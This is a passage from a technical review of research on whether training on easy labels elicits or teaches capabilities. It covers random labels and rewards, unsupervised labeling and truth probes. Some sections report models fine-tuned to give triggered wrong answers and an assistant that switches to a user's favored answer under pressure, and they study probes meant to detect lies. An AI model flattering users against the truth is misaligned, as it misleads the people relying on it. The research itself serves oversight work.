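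The random choice of weights also matters, because if a new ability had to go in one particular part of the network, a few random weights would be unlikely to be in that part. Changing them could more plausibly affect which existing abilities the model uses, since small changes in many different places might do that.

But format could easily account for up to half of the gap. If the zero-shot prompt is as poor as the one Hase and colleagues used for GSM8K, tuning 100 weights might close half of the gap just by making the model write out its working. The measure is also limited by its reliance on full fine-tuning, because a share of 95% means only that the model did almost as well as the fully tuned version, which may itself have learned little.

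Like program length, the number of weights doesn't measure how many labels were needed to set them. A hundred weights can hold only a little information, but finding good values for them still takes enough correct answers. The study presents the method as a potential way to distinguish elicitation from teaching. But a compact new skill might also fit in a few thousand weights, so the method would need a test like the one in *Bits That Count*, which used the same task and models that differed only in what they already knew.

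### Applying the measures to easy and hard questions

Neither Vergara-Browne and colleagues nor Donoway and colleagues apply their measure to models trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones. The summary of the companion experiments doesn't include such a test either. EDL would be technically hard to apply here because its definition assumes that the training and test questions come from the same distribution.

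The formula doesn't work if the test loss is measured on hard questions. Suppose a model trains on 100 easy labels. Its loss on easy questions drops from 1 bit to 0.3 after the first label, and its loss on hard questions falls from 1.8 bits to 1.2. Encoding the training labels takes 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7 bits, while encoding 100 hard labels with the final model would take 120. The formula gives the difference, −89.3 bits, which should mean that training made the model worse, although it improved on both kinds of question. The result is negative only because the model's loss is higher on hard questions than on easy ones.

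Testing on a mixture of easy and hard questions can mislead too. In another of Donoway and colleagues' toy models, a rule that saves bits on only some questions adds to the average saving in proportion to how common those questions are. If 80% of the questions are easy and the model learns a rule that saves 1 bit on each easy question and nothing on the hard ones, the average saving is still 0.8 bits.

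It would be better to calculate EDL from easy questions only and compare it with the improvement on hard ones. In the example above, the EDL on easy questions is 30.7 − 30 = 0.7 bits, and the loss on each hard question falls by 0.6 bits. So little information could hardly have taught the model much, yet it helped with every hard question, which suggests that tuning drew out what the model already knew. Other combinations of EDL and improvement would suggest other explanations.

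| Bits absorbed from easy labels | Improvement on hard questions | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Few | Large | Elicitation, or a very compact new skill |
| Many | Large | Teaching a skill that both kinds of question need, or slow elicitation |
| Many | Small | Teaching something that only easy questions need |
| Few | Small | Little left to elicit, and little taught |

Kordi and colleagues' results on ARC may belong in the last row, because their models had already been instruction-tuned and hardly improved on any level.

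The multiplication experiment suggests another design, in which researchers train one copy of a model on easy questions, leave another untrained, and measure how much information each absorbs from the same hard labels. If the easy questions had already supplied most of what the hard ones offer, the first copy would absorb much less. This measure would be a version of SGR in bits. Counting only the answer tokens could also keep a bad zero-shot prompt from inflating the result, as one probably did on GSM8K. The comparison alone wouldn't show whether the easy questions had taught the model something new or drawn out what it already knew, but the number of bits absorbed from them would help.

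Task complexity needs less adjustment, because its definition doesn't require a program's examples to resemble the test. One could write some programs using only easy examples and others using only hard ones, then compare how long each must be to reach the same accuracy on hard questions. Easy examples might have an advantage, because a model that predicts their answers well can compress them into fewer bits.

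Even without such an experiment, we can roughly estimate the information in Hase and colleagues' few-shot prompts. Ten answers to four-option questions carry about 20 bits for a model that is guessing, and fewer for Llama-2-70b, which already knew most of the answers. Twenty bits are enough to pick out one of about a million (2^20) things a model already knows how to do, but too few to contain much physics. The questions themselves add some information about the subject and style of the test.

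Those few bits could select a format or select true answers over popular ones, so a small EDL or a short program is equally consistent with both explanations.

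## Training with wrong labels or none

If correct labels teach a model the answers, training without them should produce no gain. Researchers can test this by keeping the questions and either removing the labels or replacing them with random or wrong ones. If the model still improves as much as it did with correct labels, those labels didn't teach it the answers.

A random label carries no information about the correct answer, so any improvement from training on random labels must come from the questions, the training procedure or what the model had already learned. If random labels help less than correct ones, the result is harder to interpret, because the correct labels contributed something but may only have shown the model which of its existing abilities to use.

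### Random labels in the prompt

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, ran this test on few-shot prompting. They used 26 datasets and six language models with 774 million to 175 billion weights. Each prompt normally had 16 examples, and the researchers replaced every label with one drawn at random from the possible answers. Nearly all the models lost 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

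Prompts in which every label was wrong still did better than prompts without examples. With GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, they kept 97% of the gain from correctly labeled examples on multiple-choice datasets that included ARC. This comparison is close to the control missing from Hase and colleagues' format experiment, since the questions stayed the same and only the answers changed. The result favors the format reading over the truth-seeking one.

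But the format has to include the subject and style of the examples. When Min and colleagues replaced the example questions with sentences from unrelated text, scores in most of their tests fell by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly. Hase and colleagues' trivial questions about soap and the sky may have done worse than real exam questions because their subject and style didn't match the test.

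Later work limits the claim that correct labels hardly matter. Pan and colleagues found that models learn more from the pairing of questions and labels as they get larger and their prompts get longer. Even in the original study, GPT-J's classification performance fell by nearly 10% when all the labels were wrong. A small model may also ignore wrong labels because it can't tell they are wrong. If so, the result would not carry over to a stronger model.

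### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did without outside labels altogether. In their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a base model labels the training questions itself, and the researchers then fine-tune it on those labels. Without an answer key, ICM looks for a set of labels in which each label is easy to predict from the others. It gives every possible set a score:

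score = α × Σ log P(label *i* | question *i*, all the other questions and labels) − number of contradictions

The sum measures what Wen and colleagues call mutual predictability. For each question, they put the other labeled questions in the prompt and record the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the question's own label. They then add up the logarithms. Suppose the questions are ten addition problems, each with an answer marked true or false. If the marks are correct, a model that can add should be able to predict each mark from the other nine. If it gives every mark a probability of 0.9, the sum is −1.1. If the marks are arbitrary and the model can only guess, giving each a probability of 0.5, the sum is −6.9.

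Marking every sum "true" would also make the labels very predictable, so the formula subtracts contradictions. Two different answers to the same problem can't both be true, and two responses can't each be better than the other. The number α sets the balance between predictability and contradictions. It was usually 50, and the researchers lowered it when the search rejected too many labels.

A set of 2,560 true-or-false questions can be labeled in far too many ways to try them all. ICM starts with about eight randomly labeled examples. It then picks another question, gives it the label the model finds most probable, repairs any contradictions and recalculates the score. If the score rises, ICM keeps the change. If the score falls by Δ, ICM still keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where *T* is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and drops during the search. If a change lowers the score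 by 5 points, ICM has a 61% chance of keeping it at a temperature of 10 and less than a 1% chance at a temperature of 1. This lets the search recover from bad starting labels, and ICM can also return to earlier questions and relabel them. In a test on TruthfulQA, accuracy fell only moderately when all the starting labels were wrong.

When it started with no examples, the model scored close to chance because it didn't have enough context to understand the task. The random labels at the start seem to show the model what kind of task it has, as random labels do in Min and colleagues' prompts.

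Wen and colleagues used base models from the Llama 3 family and turned every dataset into a choice between two labels. The table shows accuracy after training with labels from different sources.

| Task | ICM's labels | Correct labels | Ordinary human labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a GSM8K problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | not tested | 75.1% |
| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question true? | 90.9% | 92.0% | not tested | 81.9% |
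| Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | not available | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | see below | 77.0% |

Zero-shot accuracy on the first three tasks was often no better than guessing, even with a carefully optimized prompt, so ICM produced nearly all the gain that correct labels did. ICM also did much better than an earlier unsupervised method, which trains a probe and reached 63% on TruthfulQA.

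The blog task is the most relevant to supervision, because people are bad at it. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time on the test questions and 53.8% of the time on the 48 examples they labeled for use in prompts, which is hardly better than chance. Prompts with their labels worked much worse than prompts with correct labels, which suggests that correct labels matter.

Another comparison shows that wrong labels can do harm. Wen and colleagues took correct labels and changed some at random until they were as accurate as ICM's. The model did substantially better with ICM's labels. The researchers suspect that these labels fit the model's understanding of the task better. A random mistake breaks the pattern in the other labels, while ICM's mistakes are ones the model would make anyway. This is worrying because a model with a consistent misconception would label the questions according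 to it, and training on those labels would reinforce it.

The method also uses human information. People choose the questions, write the words "I think this Claim is" before each label, and supply the rule about contradictions. GSM8K and TruthfulQA are public, and Wen and colleagues couldn't check whether Llama's pretraining text included them.

Wen and colleagues' experiment with Claude 4 Sonnet is better evidence against contamination because it used data that the model's pretraining can't have included. The base model labeled 5,000 comparisons between replies, and the researchers trained a reward model on these labels to score replies during reinforcement learning. On average, the resulting assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding, where the researchers suspect that the human labels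 were better. Another reward model did the final scoring, so the averages have the same weakness as other preference ratings.

### Rewarding a model at random

A more extreme version of the test comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several responses to a mathematics problem, and a program gives each response 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A common training method called GRPO then compares each response with the others:

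advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

If one response out of four is correct, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the tokens in responses with positive advantages more likely and the tokens in those with negative advantages less likely.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the checking program with worse substitutes, including a coin toss. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that scored 49.4% on MATH500 before this training.

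| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH500 | Share of the gain from correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points | 100% |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 points | 93% |
| A wrong answer that the untrained model often gave | 24.1 points | 83% |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | 21.4 points | 74% |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points | 47% |

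Rewards assigned by coin toss can't have taught the model any mathematics. But rewards like this nearly always failed on models outside the Qwen family. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and OLMo2-7B made significant gains only with correct rewards.

Shao and colleagues trace much of the difference to a habit that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had. In 65% of its responses, it wrote Python code and then made up the output, because it couldn't run the code. These responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. Making each response begin with "Let's solve this using Python" produced part of the improvement without any training, raising the score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

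Code isn't the whole explanation, because rewarding wrong answers worked just as well on MATH500 when the researchers withheld the reward from every response containing code.

It is also unclear why random rewards should strengthen a habit, because their average push on any response is zero. The proposed explanation is clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token that starts at a probability of 50% gets no further push upwards after it reaches 60%. For a token that starts at 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, so it never applies. Clipping therefore favors what the model was already likely to write. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer helped reliably, and scores rose or fell by chance.

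The first version of the paper, from June 2025, left the exact mechanism open. The February 2026 revision gives clipping as the main explanation and states that the gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

Even when the gains are similar, random rewards may work by getting the model to use code, while correct rewards improve its ability to solve problems in ordinary language. Correct rewards also increased the use of code at first, but code use later declined as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. The 74% in the table therefore doesn't mean that 74% of what correct rewards do is elicitation.

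### Memorized test problems

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation, that Qwen had already seen the test. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems released in May 2025, after the Qwen models, Qwen completed none word for word and answered 2% correctly.

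This is strong evidence of contamination, but it doesn't show that contamination caused the gain. To test that, Wu and colleagues used a program to generate new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. They trained the model on 700 problems of each length and tested it on another 300. Correct rewards, which gave partial credit for close answers, steadily improved the model's performance. Random rewards produced unstable results and no reliable gain, and rewarding errors soon ruined performance. The researchers conclude that random rewards only help a model retrieve memorized answers.

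Shao and colleagues' own results support this in part. Random and wrong rewards each added 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME competition problems. On the 2025 problems, which were written after the models' training data ended, the rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

The arithmetic test is less decisive than Wu and colleagues suggest, however, because its problems differ from those in MATH500 in other ways besides being new. They are long chains of fractions and powers, with answers such as 8586.00036544592. A model may have no better method for such problems, in which case random rewards would fail even if they can draw out useful methods elsewhere. Memorized answers also can't explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when Shao and colleagues changed the numbers in familiar problems. But the model stopped using code when they retold the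 problems as different stories, so familiar wording seems to matter.

Some of the improvement may come only from format. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, a set of markers around the question, greatly lowered the base model's scores. Much of the apparent gain from training only returned the model to its score without the template. The baseline was too low, as it was for a similar reason in Hase and colleagues' GSM8K experiment.

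Better habits, memorized answers and a repaired format are all forms of elicitation, so this dispute isn't about whether random rewards teach. The dispute matters because memorized answers, unlike better habits, don't help with new questions.

### The dispute in 2026

Contamination and clipping both seem less complete as explanations for the gains from random rewards than they did in 2025. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a useful learning signal, and they also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They propose that random rewards do less damage to a model that is usually right, because it produces fewer wrong responses that could be rewarded by chance. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that such rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of task, although the model almost never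 used code. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), however, traces the gains to particular layers of the network and argues that the training switches the model from reasoning to memorized answers.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed new evidence in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They used word problems in the style of GSM8K to test versions of OLMo-2 7B saved at different points in its training. The problems were synthetic, so leaked test problems can't explain all the gains.

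| Version of the model | Average gain from correct rewards | Average gain from random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining (34 billion tokens) | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of the main pretraining stage (3,896 billion tokens) | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| After 5 billion further tokens of selected data | not reported here | 26.8 points |

At the end of the main stage, random rewards produced only about 5% of the gain from correct rewards, compared with 74% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. Whether a model needs correct labels evidently depends a lot on its earlier training.

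To check whether better responses alone explained this, Mao and colleagues trained the last two versions on the same responses, with the same coin tosses deciding the rewards. When the responses came from the earlier version, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When they came from the later version, the earlier one gained 2.9 points and the later one 13.7. Chen, Li and colleagues' explanation can't account for the difference between the two versions, because both had the same wrong responses rewarded by chance.

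In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line. In one of the 32 runs, the score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, no run scored above 23%. A model can't learn arithmetic from random tokens, so the training must be eliciting what the model already knows, and the instruction seems to determine what is elicited. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may just be learning to write out its answers more reliably.

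These best runs make the method look more useful than it is. When the later version trained on the earlier one's responses, its best run reached 80.0%, but the average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points. Across twelve versions from the later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three. Identifying the best run also requires correct answers, so choosing it reintroduces the information that the random rewards removed.

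*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review from October, still calls the cause an open question because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

### What correct labels add

Wen and colleagues designed one task on which ICM had to fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which exactly one poem contained the word "sun". That poem was always the correct choice. The model was told only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

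A 70-billion-weight model can already find the word "sun" in a poem, as the task required, but nothing indicated that it should use this ability. The researchers describe the concept as not "salient" to the model, because the sun has nothing to do with how it judges whether a poem is good. A few correct labels could have supplied the missing information. A rule unrelated to the sun would agree with each label about half the time, so its chance of fitting ten labels in a row is 1 in 1,024.

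This helps explain why a few examples can be so effective and why a model can sometimes do without them. When the wording of the task already makes one concept stand out, as it does for checking sums, the model needs little help from labels to identify it. When several concepts fit the wording, labels show which one the supervisor wants. ICM's success shows that easy labels aren't always necessary, but labels can still help. Human labels gave better results for Claude on mathematics and coding, and correct rewards improved models that random rewards didn't.

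Easy labels are less useful for telling apart concepts that usually agree. Suppose the truth and a well-informed person's opinion agree on 95% of easy questions. The chance that ten correct labels fit both is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With 100 labels, it falls to 0.6%. But if the two agree on every question easy enough for people to label, no number of easy labels can teach the model which one to follow on hard questions, where they may differ.

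For this reason, ICM's 90.9% on TruthfulQA gives only limited support to the truth-seeking reading. Without correct labels, the model found a concept much closer to the truth than to common belief, but that concept could equally be what careful, well-informed people say, as with the output-layer experiment on the same test.

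## Probes trained on easy questions

The truth-seeking reading assumes that a model represents whether a statement is true, and does so in much the same way for easy and hard statements. Probes are a good way to test this because training one doesn't change the model's weights. Suppose a probe trained only on third-grade science questions picks the right answers to college ones. Neither the model nor the probe can have learned college science from that training. Unless the probe relies on a shortcut, the model's activations must already contain information about which answers are right, in a form that easy and hard questions share.

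Most of the probes in this research are linear. A linear probe multiplies each activation *h* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ

In Llama-3.1-8B, *n* is 4,096 at each layer. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a truth direction if true statements lie further along it than false ones. A weighted sum is too simple to multiply 37 by 15, so if a linear probe separates correct products from incorrect ones, the model must have done most of the calculation.

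Researchers usually measure a probe's success by its AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random true statement higher than a random false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

### Evidence for a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested whether one direction separates true statements from false ones across topics. They wrote simple statements that LLaMA-2 models were very likely to understand, trained probes on one topic, and tested them on others. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Number comparisons contain no information about Spanish, so the two topics probably share a representation of truth.

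The truth probes must depend on something besides how likely the text is. True statements are often more likely than false ones, but this isn't so for negated statements. For example, LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate likely text from unlikely text, and these did worse than chance at identifying true statements on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable.

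They also changed the activations to test whether the direction affects what the model does. They subtracted the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. They added this difference to the activations for false translations, or subtracted it for true ones, and asked the model to label each translation as true or false. In the table, 0 means the change had no effect, and 1 means the model labeled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse.

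| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Number comparisons, larger and smaller | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The first row is strong evidence that the model uses the direction, because the topic of the test was new. The last row is harder to explain. The direction for likely text has a large effect on the model's labels even though it classifies statements poorly. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 for these translations, which may be part of the reason, but Marks and Tegmark leave the question open.

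### Finding the direction without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a truth direction without using any labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), answers each question both ways, for instance "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The probe gives the two versions probabilities of being true, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, and training minimizes

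loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

averaged over all the questions. The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small if at least one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from giving every answer a probability of 50%. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0 + 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction is "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave higher accuracy.

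On average over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for zero-shot prompting and 83.7% for probes trained with correct labels. The activations therefore contained a lot of information that CCS did not extract.

Burns and colleagues also tested how well CCS transfers between tasks. When they trained it only on Amazon reviews, where the task is just to judge whether a review is positive, its average accuracy was 71.8%, slightly higher than when they trained it on the test task itself. They speculate that the difference between right and wrong answers is especially clear in the activations for easy tasks. If so, easy examples could be better than hard ones for finding a truth direction, for reasons unrelated to teaching.

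They also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This lowered the zero-shot accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. Correct answers in the same place had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt rather than from the model imitating the mistakes.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

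A better test of latent knowledge needs a model whose answers are reliably wrong in a known way. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 such models by fine-tuning eight base models on each of 12 datasets. The training answer was correct if the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a systematic mistake if it contained Bob. In addition problems, for example, the rule for Bob was to add one to the first digit of the correct sum, so 12 + 7 = 29 was labeled true.

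Mallen and colleagues ranked the questions in each dataset by difficulty. For addition they used the size of the smaller number, and for questions about cities they used population, since models know less about small towns. In their most demanding test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. On Alice's questions the model outputs the correct answer, so a probe could learn to track either correctness or the model's output. Testing on Bob's questions, where the two can differ, shows which one the probe learned.

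They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

All three terms are AUROCs on hard questions. The floor, 0.53 on average, comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers. The ceiling, 0.87, comes from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best kind of probe reached 0.79, about three-quarters of the way from floor to ceiling.

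| Probe | How it finds its direction | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Fits the weights that best predict the labels | 68% |
| Difference in means | Subtracts the average for false from the average for true | 69% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Also corrects for activations that vary together | 60% |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Uses the activations for both possible answers | 75% |
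| Difference in means on contrast pairs | Uses the activations for both possible answers | 72% |
| CCS | Minimizes the loss above, with labels only to choose the "true" end | 54% |
| Contrastive representation clustering | Finds where the two answers' activations differ most, with labels only to choose the "true" end | 54% |

Probes on middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes tracked Bob's answer instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe's margin over chance (AUROC minus 0.5) was at least 95% of the best layer's margin. A supervisor could apply this rule using only easy questions with trustworthy answers.

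CCS and clustering don't need labeled questions, so they can also train on hard ones. Doing so made them worse, and they recovered 15% and 36% of the gap, respectively. Easy questions were better training data even for these methods, which fits Burns and colleagues' speculation.

The best probe recovered 92% of the gap for the sentiment of reviews and 88% for multiplication, but only 49% for subtraction and 40% for SciQ, a set of science questions. SciQ is the dataset most similar to Hase and colleagues' data, but its estimate is unreliable because the models' answers to Alice and Bob didn't differ much on it.

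This is the most direct evidence that a probe trained on easy questions can work on hard ones when the model's own answers are wrong, but it is weaker evidence that pretraining supplied the answers. The fine-tuning gave the models correct answers to Alice's questions, apparently including hard ones, so it may have taught them some of what the probes later found. It also encouraged the models to keep computing the correct answer, since they had to give it whenever Alice's name appeared. A model trained only on Bob's mistakes might stop computing it.

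### Prominent features other than truth

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) argues that methods like CCS find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. It proves that a probe for any yes/no property of a question can minimize the CCS loss. For example, a probe could output *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 if the question contains the word "banana", and the reverse if it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, even though the probe ignores whether the answer is true.

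The proof shows that such probes exist, not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The accuracy of CCS and two other unsupervised methods at judging the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes identified the added word instead. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. (They may have detected only whether the answer repeated her word, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge.)

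Burns and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by removing the most obvious difference between the two versions of a question, which is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". But as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out, the next most prominent difference does not necessarily reflect what the model knows.

The objection is much weaker against probes trained on labeled easy questions, because a few labels are enough to rule out a feature such as the presence of a random word. Probes trained with labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. But labels can't rule out a feature that matches the truth on every training question. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple statements can't separate truth from what people commonly believe, and easy questions in general have the same limitation.

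### Negation and longer problems

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that both CCS and a probe trained with labels "fail to generalize in very basic ways". The latter, for example, failed on statements containing "not". The authors also argue that, for conceptual reasons, such methods are unlikely to work even if language models have beliefs.

The failure on negation now looks less serious. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated statements to the training data helped with negations on other topics. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" (*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, 2026). At layers 4 to 10, these probes ranked negated statements almost perfectly backwards. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well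 on both affirmative and negated statements. Apparently, the early probes had detected something like how closely Paris and France are associated, and the model represented truth separately only in later layers.

Adding steps to the statements hindered probes more than negating them did. Poulis and colleagues kept the facts about cities the same but made the statements harder, for example by claiming that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. Probes trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for probes trained on lists of five. Relative to a baseline of 0.5, training on the easier lists produced about 22% of the gain from training on the harder ones (0.07/0.32), far less than in Hase and colleagues' experiments.

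Arithmetic gave a similar but less clear result. Probes trained on one-step sums worked well on facts about cities, with an average AUROC of 0.96, but much less well on two-step sums. Probes trained on two-step sums stayed below 0.65 on three-step ones. Training on three-step sums didn't help much either, and those probes reached only 0.59 when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct. The model couldn't write out its working and may never have calculated the answer, so there may have been little for any probe to detect.

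These results don't contradict Mallen and colleagues', because the two studies made questions harder in different ways. Using a larger number or a more obscure city leaves the number of reasoning steps about the same. Counting cities in a list requires the model to combine several facts, and it may represent the result differently. Hase and colleagues' best estimates were also lower for problems with several steps. But the harder statements in Poulis and colleagues' study were also longer, which may explain part of the drop.

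Probes also transfer unevenly between subjects. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that they transfer among three sets of factual questions but generally fail on new tasks. A supervisor would be wise to train a probe on easy questions from the same subject as the hard ones.

### Answers that please the user

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent test. Peter Hase, who suggested the truth-seeking reading in 2024, is a co-author. The team collected statements whose truth depends on definitions, facts, logic, a work of fiction or ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any one of these types worked well on the others.

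The same probes, trained on the ordinary statements, almost completely failed to detect sycophantic answers, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Ying and colleagues collected these answers by asking the model science and mathematics questions, then asking again with a note from a user who claimed to be an expert and favored a particular answer. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the user's choice. A probe trained on all the types of data together did well on all of them, so a general truth direction exists, but training on one type of statement doesn't necessarily find it.

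Post-training seems to make the problem worse. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the tuned version. A probe trained on easy, honest answers may therefore be least reliable when a tuned assistant is answering a user who is confidently wrong.

Ying and colleagues can predict almost exactly how well a probe will transfer (*R*² = 0.98) from a measure of how similar it is to a probe trained on the test data:

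similarity = *w*ₐᵀΣ*w*ᵦ / √(*w*ₐᵀΣ*w*ₐ × *w*ᵦᵀΣ*w*ᵦ)

Here *w*ₐ and *w*ᵦ are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. The measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. We would expect a probe to do well on a task if it agrees with one trained on that task. A supervisor with no labels for hard questions couldn't train the second probe, so the measure can be used to explain failures afterwards but not to predict them.

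Lies can sometimes be detected without a probe. Researchers at Anthropic found that asking a model to classify its own statements as truthful or not gave an average AUROC of 0.82, even though some of the lies came from fine-tuning. They also tried truth probes, but their best method, which reached 0.88, was to prompt a model they had tuned for honesty.

### What a successful probe proves

If a probe trained on easy questions works on hard ones, the model's activations contain information about the hard answers, and a weighted sum can extract it. This favors elicitation over teaching, especially for an untuned base model like the one Hase and colleagues used, because the model had the information before anyone trained it on the task. But the probe has to do much better than chance. Mallen and colleagues found that probes with random weights often separated true from false answers reasonably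 well once labels were used to choose which end of the direction meant "true".

A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model uses the information when it answers. Ying and colleagues found that pushing activations along their general truth direction made the model's answers slightly worse, while directions specific to one type of statement made it more confident in correct answers. Marks and Tegmark found the reverse for their direction for likely text, which was inaccurate as a probe but had a large effect on the answers.

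The probes' success shows even less about fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on easy questions might make the model base its answers on the same direction that the probe found, as the truth-seeking reading suggests. It might also just make the model attempt every question in the right format, without otherwise changing its processing. Either would raise accuracy on hard questions, so the similar scores Hase and colleagues found for probes and fine-tuned models don't show which happened.

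An experiment could test whether the gain from fine-tuning on easy questions depends on a truth direction. Researchers can remove a direction from a model's activations, as Ying and colleagues did for other purposes. They could find a truth direction using easy questions, remove it from both the original model and a copy fine-tuned on easy questions, and compare the two on hard questions. If the fine-tuned copy lost its advantage while the original model's score hardly changed, the gain probably depended on that direction. If the advantage survived, fine-tuning must have worked at least partly in some other way.

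## Facts the model never learned

If fine-tuning only draws out what a model already knows, it should work quickly on facts the model has and fail on facts it has never seen. To test this, researchers have to find out what a model knows before they fine-tune it. Simple factual questions are the best material, because nobody can work out the capital of Peru from the capital of France. If a fine-tuned model correctly answers a question whose answer wasn't in the fine-tuning data, it either already knew the fact or guessed well.

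### Sorting facts by what the model knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested one model, Google's mid-sized base model PaLM 2-S, on questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They asked each question with ten different few-shot prompts, and for each prompt they collected the model's top answer and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They used these answers to sort the facts into four classes.

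- **Highly known:** the top answer was right with every prompt. The model always named Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind.
- **Maybe known:** the top answer was right with only some prompts.
- **Weakly known:** the top answer was never right, but a sampled one sometimes was.
- **Unknown:** none of the 170 answers was right. The model never placed Benedict in Hubbard County.

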